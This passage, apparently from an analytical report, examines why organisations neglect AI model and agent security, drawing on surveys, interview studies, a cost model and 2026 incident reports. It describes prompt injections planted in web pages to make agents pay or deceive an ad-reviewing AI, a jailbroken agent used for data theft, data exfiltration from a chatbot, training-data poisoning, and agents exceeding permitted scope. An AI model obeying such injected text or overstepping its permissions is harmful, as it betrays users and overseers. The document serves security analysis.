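Responsibility for AI security was often unclear. The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation had not established who was accountable. Respondents in this last group were about twice as likely as those whose CISO was accountable to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser infers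 that many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. That is plausible, but the group was small, and an organisation that has only just started using AI might lack both an owner and controls.

Proofpoint's *State of AI Security 2025* (2025), a security vendor's survey of 275 security and business leaders, reported that chief information officers controlled AI security decisions and that CISOs ranked fourth. The answer may depend on who is asked, because business leaders and security staff may have different views of who is in charge. A CISO may also be accountable for a system that another executive decided to buy.

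### What agents may do and who can check

An attack on an agent does more damage if the agent has broad permissions, and takes longer to investigate if nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. Several surveys from 2026, most of them produced or paid for by security vendors, cover these points.

Netskope (2026), which sells tools for monitoring and controlling cloud and AI use, reported how often agents have write access (permission to change things as well as read them). The figures were 53% for collaboration tools, 40% for email, 25% for code repositories and 8% for identity providers, the systems that control who can log in. The last figure is perhaps the most worrying, because an attacker who hijacks an agent with write access to an identity provider may be able to create new accounts, whereas write access to email lets them send messages in the company's name.

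Netskope also reported that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. This is less alarming than it sounds, because ordinary computer logs also record events after they happen, and having a person approve every harmless search would be pointless. The important question is whether a person must approve actions that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting files, and the 91% figure does not measure this.

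Records are of little use unless they identify the agent. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives figures on how organisations represent an agent when it acts in their systems. Respondents could report more than one method.

| How the agent appears in the system | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
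| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

If several agents share an account, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them sent a customer's file to a stranger. An agent that acts under an employee's identity may be able to do whatever that employee can do, and the record will suggest that the employee did it.

Some evidence suggests that organisations do take security seriously. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* describes a survey of 1,878 IT and security practitioners by the research firm Ponemon Institute, sponsored by the software company OpenText. Asked why their organisation would not adopt agents, 43% cited a lack of proper risk and security controls, the most common reason, ahead of complex integration (38%) and high costs (32%). If those organisations would otherwise use agents, they are giving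 up capability for security. But the security practitioners who gave this reason may not be the people who decide whether to adopt agents.

The same survey gives a rare measure of how answers vary with rank. Asked whether their organisation had tools or processes to respond to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injections, 65% of top executives said yes, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. Executives may know of plans and contracts that technicians have not seen, though technicians are more likely to know whether a tool is switched on. Changing the mix of ranks in a survey can move its headline figure by up to 30 points, which is another reason for caution about the Forum's 64%.

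### How vendors' surveys can mislead

A company that sells security products benefits when readers conclude that they are in danger and that existing tools are inadequate. Even if it doesn't invent its figures, its choices of whom to survey, what to ask and which answers to put in the headline can each shift the result.

The results depend heavily on who was surveyed. In the survey that Help Net Security covered, only 15% of respondents said their organisation did not use AI agents in production. In the Ponemon survey, 38% had adopted agents fully or partially. In the British government's random sample, 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools of any kind. The British survey is the most likely of the three to describe the typical organisation. Percentages from the others apply to organisations unusually advanced in their use of AI, or at least to organisations whose staff chose to answer a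 survey about it.

Survey questions can also group minor effects with major ones. The access-management vendor Apono reported that 98% of cybersecurity respondents said concerns about security and data had slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of agent projects. 24x7's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds* opens by saying that nearly all cybersecurity leaders are "actively slowing" adoption. But the 98% would include a respondent whose company had added one short review to one project, even if the project launched on schedule.

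Results often suit the sponsor. In *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) by Darktrace, which sells defensive AI, 96% of security leaders said that such AI significantly improves their capabilities. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). The alliance is a non-profit industry body, so its name may make the report look more independent than it is. The alliance published a statement in which Zenity's chief executive said that agents routinely exceed their permitted scope at nine in ten organisations, and concluded that security has to operate while agents are running. That may well be right, but Zenity sells this kind of security.

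Two surveys released in April 2026 seem to disagree about whether companies can see what their AI is doing. Netskope reported that 94% of respondents had gaps in their view of AI activity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which the vendor Token Security commissioned, reported that most enterprises claim strong visibility into their agents, though it also found widespread use of AI that companies had not approved. Respondents to both surveys could be answering honestly, because a security manager can have a good view of the company's approved agents and still have gaps elsewhere.

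Budget figures are also hard to interpret. Netskope reported that 90% of organisations increased their AI security budgets this year, yet 29% felt less secure than 12 months earlier. The 90% would include organisations that went from spending almost nothing to spending slightly more, and it doesn't show how much faster spending on AI itself grew.

Some publishers acknowledge these limits. TechInformed's *Seven in 10 firms see AI code flaws in production* covers a Purple Book Community survey of more than 650 senior security decision-makers. The community's report warns readers to treat self-reported answers as rough indications, not precise measurements. The results support this caution, since 83% of security leaders said their tools effectively detect vulnerabilities in AI-written code, while 70% of organisations reported confirmed or suspected vulnerabilities of this kind in systems already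 in use.

Comparisons within one survey are usually more reliable than its headline percentages, because a biased choice of respondents tends to affect both sides of the comparison. The difference between executives and technicians in the Ponemon survey is therefore more useful than either figure alone. The same applies to the finding that agents' components have fewer dedicated controls than other AI assets. Figures about specific actions also deserve more weight than figures about confidence. IANS Research, which sells advice to security chiefs, reports in *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* that 29% of organisations have tested their AI security. "Tested" could cover anything from a checklist to a determined attack, yet the share is still less than half of the 64% who told the World Economic Forum that they assess AI tools before deploying them.

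## The view that developers do not know the risk and nobody owns it

According to one explanation, most companies leave their models undefended through oversight rather than by choice. To defend a model, someone at the company has to know that the attacks exist, find out whether the model is vulnerable and be responsible for fixing it. If any of these is missing, the model stays undefended, even if the company would willingly pay for security. If so, better courses and clearer job descriptions could correct the problem.

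The explanation is plausible because few people train in both machine learning and security. Many who build models studied statistics, engineering or finance, where students seldom learn to plan for an attacker, while security staff learned to protect networks and code. Earlier interviews are consistent with this explanation. Some organisations that Kumar and colleagues spoke to left the risk of attacks on models to their suppliers, and some of Bieringer and colleagues' participants confused such attacks with ordinary break-ins.

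### Interviews with 21 practitioners

The best evidence for this view comes from an interview study that Mink and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether companies defended their models, and this team wanted to know what kept companies from doing so. They recruited 21 data scientists and data engineers, nearly all through the freelancing site Upwork, though 12 had full-time jobs. The interviews lasted 80 minutes on average. Only three participants named computer science as their degree subject, and others had studied biology, finance or aerospace engineering.

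The recruitment text did not mention security or privacy, so the study avoided attracting people who already cared about them. The interviewers left both subjects out of their opening questions to see whether anyone would bring them up. They defined adversarial machine learning only later.

Nearly half of the participants did not know of adversarial machine learning. Only one had implemented a defence, only one had tested a model for vulnerability to attack before release, and none monitored their models for attacks. Lack of awareness does not fully explain this, because at least 11 participants said they had heard of the subject and at most one of them had done anything about it. Some, however, had confused it with generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two models against each other to produce realistic images.

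### Why the subject never came up

Participants said machine learning changes too fast for anyone to follow all of it, so they learned what their projects, their employers' compliance training or their degrees required. All three hardly covered attacks on models.

Clients and managers often set the project requirements, but participants doubted that either group knew about the attacks. Compliance training covered passwords and phishing. One participant had earned certificates to convince large clients that the firm took data privacy seriously, so clients can make practitioners learn a subject if they know to ask for it. But Mink and colleagues knew of no such certificate for adversarial machine learning.

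Three participants had encountered the subject at university, all in master's programmes. Two of their courses consisted mostly of reading research papers, and the third included two or three lectures on the subject. All three participants could name a threat to real systems, but none could describe a concrete defence.

Others had come across the attacks by chance in podcasts or on Reddit, where the coverage focused on how attackers get in and seldom on how to stop them. Research papers describe defences, but one participant estimated that only one in ten practitioners they knew could read those papers. One participant's company held lunches where staff presented their work to other teams, but the participant could not recall any talk on security.

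Some participants did not think they were missing anything, and one regarded computer science and cybersecurity as "completely separate fields". Others wanted to learn more as soon as the interviewers had explained the attacks, as one would expect if ignorance were the main obstacle.

The clearest exception was a data scientist who worked for a defence intelligence agency. This was the only participant who recalled a task that explicitly took attacks into account, and the only one with colleagues who specialised in the security of machine learning. The participant said the subject "sounds like a boogeyman" to many engineers. Even in defence, clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it. Expertise may explain the difference, but so may working in a field where people expect adversaries, and one case can't separate the two.

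### Why practitioners could not judge their own risk

Participants measured their models' accuracy carefully, but a low error rate on ordinary inputs doesn't show that a model will make few errors under attack. Some teams tried by hand to make their models fail, and one participant promised colleagues "a treat if you can break the model". Others entered negative numbers, very large numbers or complex sentences. These tests catch accidental failures, but an attacker can search systematically for the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong answer, and few people would find that change by guessing.

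Monitoring had similar gaps. One participant's team compared incoming data with data from a month earlier, and others waited for clients to report errors. Either practice might reveal poisoning that makes a model noticeably worse, but would probably miss a single altered input. A company that relies on such checks may believe that nobody has attacked it only because it has no way of noticing.

Some participants knew about the attacks but misunderstood what an attacker needs. One, who worked for a contractor that let outsiders query its models, thought that only someone who had got deep into the company's internal systems could construct adversarial examples. But an attacker can construct them by sending queries and studying the replies. Another, who worked in banking, was "not that concerned" because the security team would be the first line of defence. But the bank's clients could query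 models trained on sensitive financial data, and a dishonest client could extract some of that data without breaking into the bank's systems.

Several of these misconceptions appeared during the interviews, just after the interviewers had given a definition and examples, and only a detailed discussion cleared them up. A short awareness course may therefore not solve the problem, because staff could finish it knowing the names of the attacks but wrongly believing that their own system is safe.

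### Why nobody fixed the models

An attack on a model can involve the work of several teams. If an attacker plants a backdoor in training data, the tampering happens while one team collects the data, the last chance to remove it may come when another team trains the model, and the harm appears only when customers use the product. The participants' teams rarely shared the information needed to trace such an attack. Data scientists did not know how others had gathered or checked the data, and data engineers did not know what the models would do with it. Several assumed that data from a client or from inside the company was safe. The participant in banking had never worked on a project with the security team and said that they lived in "two different sets of worlds".

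Responsibility was just as unclear. When asked whose job it was to protect the models, or who would answer for a breach, one participant named the security programmer, another the web developers, a third the security or IT staff and a fourth the company's owner. A fifth said that where they had worked, "nobody cares about this". Protection then depends on who is on the project. A few participants acted on their own initiative, such as one who removed private information from a dataset without being asked.

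Participants who wanted a defence often could not find one. Many said they would look for a ready-made package. Several free toolkits existed, but none of these participants knew of any.

The remaining obstacles were time, money and accuracy. One participant said that project schedules were so short that there was "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". The data scientist in defence thought a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate. A participant who worked on economic forecasts thought a bank would not accept this because it did not want to lose money: "The accuracy is very important for them." This participant thought the security staff had to adapt instead.

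### Whether ignorance or priority comes first

More knowledge would not remove these last obstacles. A course on adversarial examples would not give developers more time, and the bank could understand the attacks perfectly and still prefer the more accurate model. Lack of knowledge may explain only some cases of undefined responsibility, since a company may leave a task unassigned because nobody has thought of it or because nobody wants to pay for it.

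Defenders of the ignorance view can answer that the people who set schedules and budgets may be the ones who do not know the risk. One participant expected customers to accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse. If so, teaching customers and managers would be more useful than teaching engineers. But the participant's expectation was a guess about how other people would react, as was the remark about the bank.

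Developers' ignorance of attacks may also result from the low priority given to security. If practitioners learn only what clients and employers require, they will remain ignorant of attacks for as long as nobody requires a defence. Mink and colleagues call their study a root cause analysis, but their interviews can't establish whether ignorance causes the low priority or results from it. The study aimed to identify barriers, not measure how common they were, and it did not test the effect of removing one.

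*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from a review of 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, transparency and privacy as well as security. Awareness of these subjects clearly rose. In one of the studies, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. European practitioners were consistently more aware than others and often credited EU legal requirements, especially the data protection regulation GDPR.

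Responsible AI remained a low priority even as awareness rose. More than 120 of the 161 papers, some from 2024 and 2025, reported that companies often put it behind other development work. More than 120 also reported that practitioners lacked expertise or training. At least 80 papers must therefore have reported both problems, so it is hard to tell from this literature how much would change if companies fixed only one.

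The comparison with security is imperfect because most of these studies concern fairness or explainability. When a model treats applicants unfairly, the applicants suffer first, whereas an attack on a fraud detector costs the bank money directly. Awareness of the risk might therefore improve security more than it has improved fairness.

### Whether training leads to better defences

If ignorance is the main cause, people who receive training should then defend their models better. Nobody in this literature has tested that directly. Grosse and colleagues found a link between respondents' self-reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning and their organisations' security measures, but this doesn't show that knowledge leads to better security, because people who are already worried may seek out the knowledge. They also found no difference in concern about attacks between 48 respondents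 in technical roles and 91 others, so working closely with models doesn't seem to be enough to make people worry about attacks.

Kakkad and colleagues tried training 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University with capture-the-flag exercises, which are security puzzles that reveal a hidden code when solved. Each student had 15 minutes for each of two puzzles and answered the same attitude questions before and after the exercises. More students disagreed afterwards with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated.

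The study provides little evidence on whether such training works. Twelve students solved the first puzzle, in which players fed sentences to a model until it classified products confidently, but this involved no attack. In the second, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would misclassify a cookie, and nobody solved it. The students therefore changed their answers without having carried out the attack. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had advertised for "security or CTF enthusiasts", so ten of the 15 students already specialised in information security and only two in AI. The study measured opinions and did not follow the students into jobs where they might have defended a model.

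There is better evidence from ordinary software that information changes what developers build. Mink and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which researchers, including Yasemin Acar from their own team, controlled which sources Android developers could consult. Those who could use only Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, wrote significantly less secure code than those who had the official documentation or books. But the secure way to write app code is usually known and has few drawbacks, which is often untrue of defences for models.

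Mink and colleagues recommend teaching both the attacks and the defences in introductory courses, because many practitioners never take a master's degree. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that AI agents have become too complex for typical developers to secure, and that developers often leave security to vague instructions in the model's prompt or to users who can't judge the risk. It therefore recommends protection that works without expertise, such as a hardened sandbox (a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach) that a developer can add with a simple command.

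Ready-made protection has a clear advantage because improving a few widely used tools is easier than training every developer. It would also suit the participants who said they would look for a package. But a sandbox only limits the damage. An agent with permission to send email can still follow an injected instruction to send one. And unless the protection is on by default, somebody has to know it exists and decide to use it.

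### Whether a named owner is enough

In the 2026 survey by Zeltser and Yu, organisations with nobody accountable for AI security more often lacked dedicated controls. The missing owner may not be the cause, because a company that takes security seriously is likely to both appoint an owner and buy controls. For ordinary software, Mink and colleagues cite a survey of app developers in which security updates were more frequent when security experts were involved. Fewer than a quarter of the developers had access to such experts.

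Proposals differ on who should own the risk. *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (2021) suggests that everyone concerned should share the work, because infrastructure engineers help to deploy models but adversarial defences need varied knowledge. Each person may then assume that someone else has done it, as the participants in the interviews did. Mink and colleagues want companies to assign the responsibility explicitly and to support "champions", enthusiasts within a team who promote security. They also warn that a designated expert can give everyone else an excuse to stop thinking about security.

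Deng and colleagues give some reason to think that making this work part of someone's job changes practice. In early studies, employees often tested models for unfairness only after a public incident or because one of them cared. Studies published after 2023 describe established procedures and specialists whose job includes this work. But those specialists reported small teams, too little time, and resistance from leaders when their work would delay a launch.

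Giving someone a security title may achieve very little if they have no authority. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems as testers or did closely related work. Eleven said that testing began only after the software was built, when a serious finding would mean expensive changes. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, their boss hinted that they should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another team got far enough into weather-prediction software to pause the sensors connected to the AI. Managers ordered the attacks to stop, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

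These are individual accounts, and the sample has limitations. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, five were university researchers, and many mainly looked for harmful content. Still, both organisations described had people assigned to find weaknesses. Those people found them or were on course to, but neither organisation had a manager willing to accept the consequences.

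To test either remedy convincingly, a large company could give training, or an owner with the power to delay a launch, to half of its teams at random. The same testers would then attack every team's models. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only two used controlled experiments of any kind.

### Companies that know and release anyway

Critics of the view that developers do not know the risk can point to companies with expert security teams that still release systems they know are vulnerable. OpenAI, for example, launched a web browser with a built-in agent in October 2025 while publicly calling prompt injection an unsolved problem. Security training, or a job description that made someone responsible for the risk, would not have told the company anything new.

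One reply is that few firms can afford the specialists whom the data scientist in defence described. Far more resemble the interviewees' employers, where hardly anyone had considered the attacks. At those firms, lack of knowledge is an obstacle, even if it is not the only one.

The reply is right about the number of firms, but a few developers supply models to many others, and deployers inherit those models' weaknesses. Companies outside the largest laboratories also neglect risks they know about. An engineer who worked on AI-generated content for an e-commerce platform told Ren and colleagues that the company did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". The engineer reasoned that regulators would leave such a company alone, while the safest company would give its customers a worse product.

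## The view that low priority fits the actual threat

A company can know that its models are vulnerable, employ people who understand the attacks and still decide that its security budget would do more good if spent on ordinary security. Some researchers and practitioners think this decision was usually correct. They reason that attackers take the cheapest route to what they want, and for most criminals a phishing email or a stolen password costs less than an attack on a model. Much of the research that makes models look easy to attack also assumes access that outsiders seldom have.

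The argument developed between about 2018 and 2023, before many companies gave AI agents access to email accounts and payments. So its premises could have been true then and be false now.

### What a real attacker would do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Most of them worked at Google Brain, an AI lab at Google. They found that well over fifty papers on defences against adversarial examples used much the same rules: the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly, often so little that a person wouldn't notice. They looked for a real product whose attackers would be bound by these rules and found no compelling example. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still called it unclear how these rules applied to deployed systems.

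Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss one could compute a pattern of stickers, which takes expertise and may fail in different light or from another angle. Knocking the sign over is easier and always works. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because some blow over in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists invisible changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately.

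They reasoned similarly about a checkpoint with both a face-recognition camera and a guard. Other researchers had fooled face recognition with specially made glasses, but an intruder who also has to get past the guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise because it fools both the camera and the guard.

Attackers do target models, and Gilmer and colleagues list people who were already evading automated detection for profit. Spammers put advertisements into images designed to get past filters, and pirates streaming pay-per-view boxing matches cropped the picture or filmed a television screen so that copyright detectors would not recognise the footage. They made large, obvious changes because nothing prevented it, and a defence against tiny changes would not have stopped them. The paper is a good argument against paying for that kind of defence, but it gives a spam filter's owner no reason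 to spend less on security overall.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a team of academics and practitioners, looked for evidence of what attackers do by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. Many of the attacks in research papers rely on gradients, which show which small changes to an input would most affect a model's output.

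*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also uses data from a cybersecurity company that detected phishing websites with deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 samples, which human experts then had to sort. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found decades-old tricks. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

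Attackers were therefore getting past a deployed model, or at least confusing it, with low-effort methods. Judging by the data, a company should defend against old tricks first, though one that remembered only the paper's title might conclude that it could ignore evasion. The experts saw only pages that the detector was unsure about, so the 9,000 would not have included an attack that made it confidently accept a fake page. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

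Laboratory attacks may also fail in practice because a deployed model is usually one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending many queries to learn how the model responds. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Spammers have to get past every layer, and they don't get immediate results to learn from.

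Researchers have seldom measured what it costs to attack a model, so it is hard to check whether doing so is an attacker's cheapest route. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour. Papers about attacks usually counted queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. A criminal who values time might prefer the approach that needed more queries.

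### Who can reach a company's model

The premise about unrealistic access has better data behind it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, following their earlier survey of 139. They asked what outsiders could see, change or query in the respondents' AI systems, and compared the answers with the assumptions in research papers.

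| Attack | Common assumption in research | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) | 71.6% gave outsiders no access to training data |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | The attacker can inspect the model and submit inputs | 4.1% gave outsiders both kinds of access |
| Evasion without seeing inside the model | The attacker needs 100–1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 34.6% allowed outsiders to submit inputs without access to the model, but only 4.8% set a limit of 100–1,000 queries |

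Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. This criticism is fair for attacks that require full knowledge of the model, but the comparison of query limits exaggerates the gap between research and practice. An attack that needs up to 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, and about 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000, most of them with no limit. Grosse and colleagues make the same point about model stealing.

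The poisoning figures also understate companies' exposure. A company can keep outsiders away from its final dataset and still fill it with material from the internet. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, at least 42% took some of it from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% took a model from someone else and trained it further, so an attacker could tamper with the original model instead. In experiments, about 250 documents compromised language models of very different sizes, which suggests that an attacker may need much less than 10% of the data.

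The percentages describe access, not successful attacks, and respondents may not have known about every way to gain access. The survey also left out people who only used services such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about deployers of chatbots and agents.

Even when outsiders have little access, low spending is a rational decision only if someone has considered the risk, and the evidence that companies do so is mixed. In the 2023 survey, respondents' knowledge of AI security had no detectable relationship with how much access outsiders had, so many companies may have closed their systems for other reasons and been safe by accident. But in the earlier survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents why they considered an attack irrelevant. The most common reason for both poisoning (14 answers) and evasion (11) was that outsiders could not reach the necessary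 data. Others doubted that an attacker would have a motive. One respondent's training data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself, which is a good reason not to worry much about poisoning. In five of the answers about evasion, however, respondents confused the data a model learns from with the inputs it receives later.

### How much a rational company would spend

Even if the threat is small, a company still has to decide how much to spend on it. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of this decision. Let v be the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing, L the loss from a breach, and S(z) the chance of a breach after the company spends z. Spending lowers the expected loss from vL to S(z)L, so the net benefit is

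(v − S(z))L − z.

The company should choose the z that maximizes this, which means spending until one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

To get a figure, one has to assume how quickly spending reduces the risk. A simple form that Gordon and Loeb's analysis covers is

S(z) = v/(az + 1),

where a measures how effective the spending is. Suppose that v is 0.2, L is $10 million and a is 0.00001 per dollar, which means that the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach. One more dollar reduces the expected loss by avL/(az + 1)² dollars. This equals one dollar when az + 1 = √(avL). Here avL is 20 and its square root is about 4.47, so the best z is 3.47/0.00001, or about $347,000. The chance of a breach falls from 20% to 0.2/4.47, or about 4.5%.

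The company therefore deliberately accepts some risk. Reducing the chance of a breach to 1% would cost $1.9 million and leave an expected loss of $100,000. The total of $2 million equals the expected loss from doing nothing.

Gordon and Loeb showed that, for the breach functions they studied, the best spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss *vL*. In this example the limit is about $736,000, and the best spending is less than half of that. The following cases, which all use the same value of *a*, show that the best amount depends heavily on the threat and on what is at stake.

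| Chance of a breach without spending | Loss | Best spending | Chance of a breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 million | $347,000 | 4.5% |
| 5% | $10 million | $124,000 | 2.2% |
| 1% | $10 million | $0 | 1% |
| 1% | $50 million | $124,000 | 0.45% |

The third row is the clearest case for low priority. The company faces an expected loss of $100,000 but should still spend nothing on defence, because even the first dollar spent would save no more than a dollar. In the fourth row, the same model becomes able to cause a loss five times as large, and it becomes worth spending $124,000 even though attackers are no more likely to succeed.

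The 37% limit doesn't always hold. Suppose $1.5 million would remove a 20% risk of losing $10 million, but any smaller sum would achieve nothing because attackers would find the openings that remained. The company should spend the $1.5 million, even though that is 75% of the expected loss of $2 million. The model also omits losses that fall on other people and treats the chance of a breach as fixed, although attackers may move to whichever company is least protected.

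A company also needs an estimate of v, and for attacks on models it has few past cases from which to make one.

### The record before agents

Attacks on automated filters are old and common. Besides the spammers and pirates that Gilmer and colleagues describe, others have tried to shift what Gmail's spam filter accepts. Far fewer attacks on other kinds of model are on record. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and three of the 139 practitioners in the earlier survey described what looked like deliberate attacks.

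Lists of "real-world" attacks can exaggerate how many real attacks have occurred. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines such cases, mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It finds that some attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted, and that academics carried out some of them without malice, occasionally against products in use. Such cases prove that a system has a weakness but don't show how often criminals exploit it, which a company needs to know to set its budget.

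### Criminal use of AI and criminal attacks on AI

News reports from 2026 describe many more incidents, but most of the criminals with documented gains used AI as a tool against ordinary computer systems. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) and *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describe one such operation. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a case in Spain. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) and *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal) describe attackers with little technical skill.

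Other reports describe attacks aimed at AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers injections that the team observed on the web, including a scam page written to deceive an AI that reviews advertisements.

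| Incident | Role of AI | Documented gain or harm | Who found or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, more than 100 attacks (September 2026) | Tool | 27 organisations compromised, more than 600,000 card records stolen | The security firm Gambit |
| Data breach in Spain (September 2026) | Tool | Personal data | Spain's data protection agency |
| Low-skilled hacker using Claude and Codex (June 2026) | Tool | 14 companies breached | Fadilpašić, for TechRadar |
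| More than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls attacked (November 2026) | Tool, after a jailbreak | 10 GB of data stolen | The security firm SOCRadar |
| Websites urging agents to make payments (July 2026) | Target | The text shows an attempt, not a payment | The security firm Zscaler |
| Scam page aimed at an AI advertisement reviewer (2026) | Target | The page shows an attempt, not an approval | Unit 42 |

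The first four rows are weak evidence on whether companies should protect their models, because the attacks didn't depend on the victims using AI. They may strengthen the case for ordinary security. Gambit put the cost at about $25 per target. At that rate, 100 attacks would have cost the criminal roughly $2,500, and the criminal obtained more than 600,000 card records. As AI makes conventional break-ins this cheap, criminals have less reason to learn how to attack models.

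The jailbroken agent is a partial exception, because an attack on a model contributed to the crime. But the banks and town halls suffered the damage, and the developer's own loss, L, may have been close to zero.

Most of these findings come from companies that sell protection, and Spain's data protection agency is the only public authority among the table's sources. Security firms choose which cases to publicise and how to describe them, though that doesn't make the thefts doubtful.

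Demonstrations by researchers are separate from criminal attacks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. In August, according to The Hacker News, the security company Adversa described an attack on the chatbot Grok that sent data to an attacker's server when a user asked for a summary of a web page. Adversa had tried the attack 20 times since June and succeeded 40% of the time. It reported no criminal use. A demonstration like this is good evidence of how often an attack succeeds against present defences. But the chance of a breach, S(z), also depends on how many criminals will try, which a demonstration can't show.

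Google looked for those attempts in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). Its researchers searched monthly snapshots of the public web, each containing 2–3 billion pages, for known injection phrases. An AI model then judged whether the text was out of place, and people checked the results. Many matches came from articles explaining prompt injection. Most of the actual injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, instructions about how to summarise a page, or efforts to keep AI systems away. A small number were written to steal data and others to delete files, but they were crude and looked mostly like individuals' experiments.

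Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, but one interval is a poor basis for a forecast, and Google did not publish the underlying counts. The researchers also excluded most social media, and their search could miss injections with unusual wording. Help Net Security covered this study and another by the security company Forcepoint under the title *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which is more alarming than Google's findings support.

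In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* gave perhaps the best evidence that the old argument still applied to most criminals. Proofpoint had seen fewer of them switch to attacking AI systems than many security leaders expected, and suspected that they had little incentive to switch while "targeting people" was "still highly effective". It also acknowledged that most reports of prompt injection came from researchers. A company that sells security gains nothing by playing down a threat, so these observations deserve more weight than its warnings.

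But Proofpoint also found criminals advertising tools that produce injections for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. The tools were still experimental, but their price matters more than their quality because it suggests that buyers may soon need no expertise.

### Attacks that nobody notices

A short list of incidents is weak evidence of safety if victims can't detect the attacks. None of the 21 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers centered around 50 but varied widely, and the researchers discarded the question as uninformative.

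Injections against agents can be especially hard to detect. The agent uses its own valid credentials to send a file or change a record, so the attack may look like routine work in the company's logs. A user who later discovers a mistake may blame it on the model's unreliability.

Even when criminals use AI as a tool, discovery can depend on luck. According to Faisal, researchers learned about the nine-day campaign against European banks and town halls because the operator left the stolen data and 1,801 instructions to the agent on an open server. If the operator had been more careful, the campaign might have remained unknown.

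Suppose companies record successful attacks on 2% of their models a year but notice only one in five, so the true rate is 10%. In the Gordon–Loeb example with a $10 million loss, the best level of spending rises from about $41,000 to about $216,000. A company that relied on the recorded rate would spend less than a fifth of what it should, and its low spending on monitoring would keep the recorded rate low.

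This reasoning could justify any budget if one assumed enough invisible attacks. Some kinds of loss are hard to hide. Customers complain when money disappears, and stolen card numbers turn up in fraud, even if nobody knows how the thief got them. If criminals were regularly emptying accounts by hijacking agents, investigators would probably have traced several cases by now. It is much more plausible that attackers are copying documents on a large scale without being noticed.

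### Where the argument still holds

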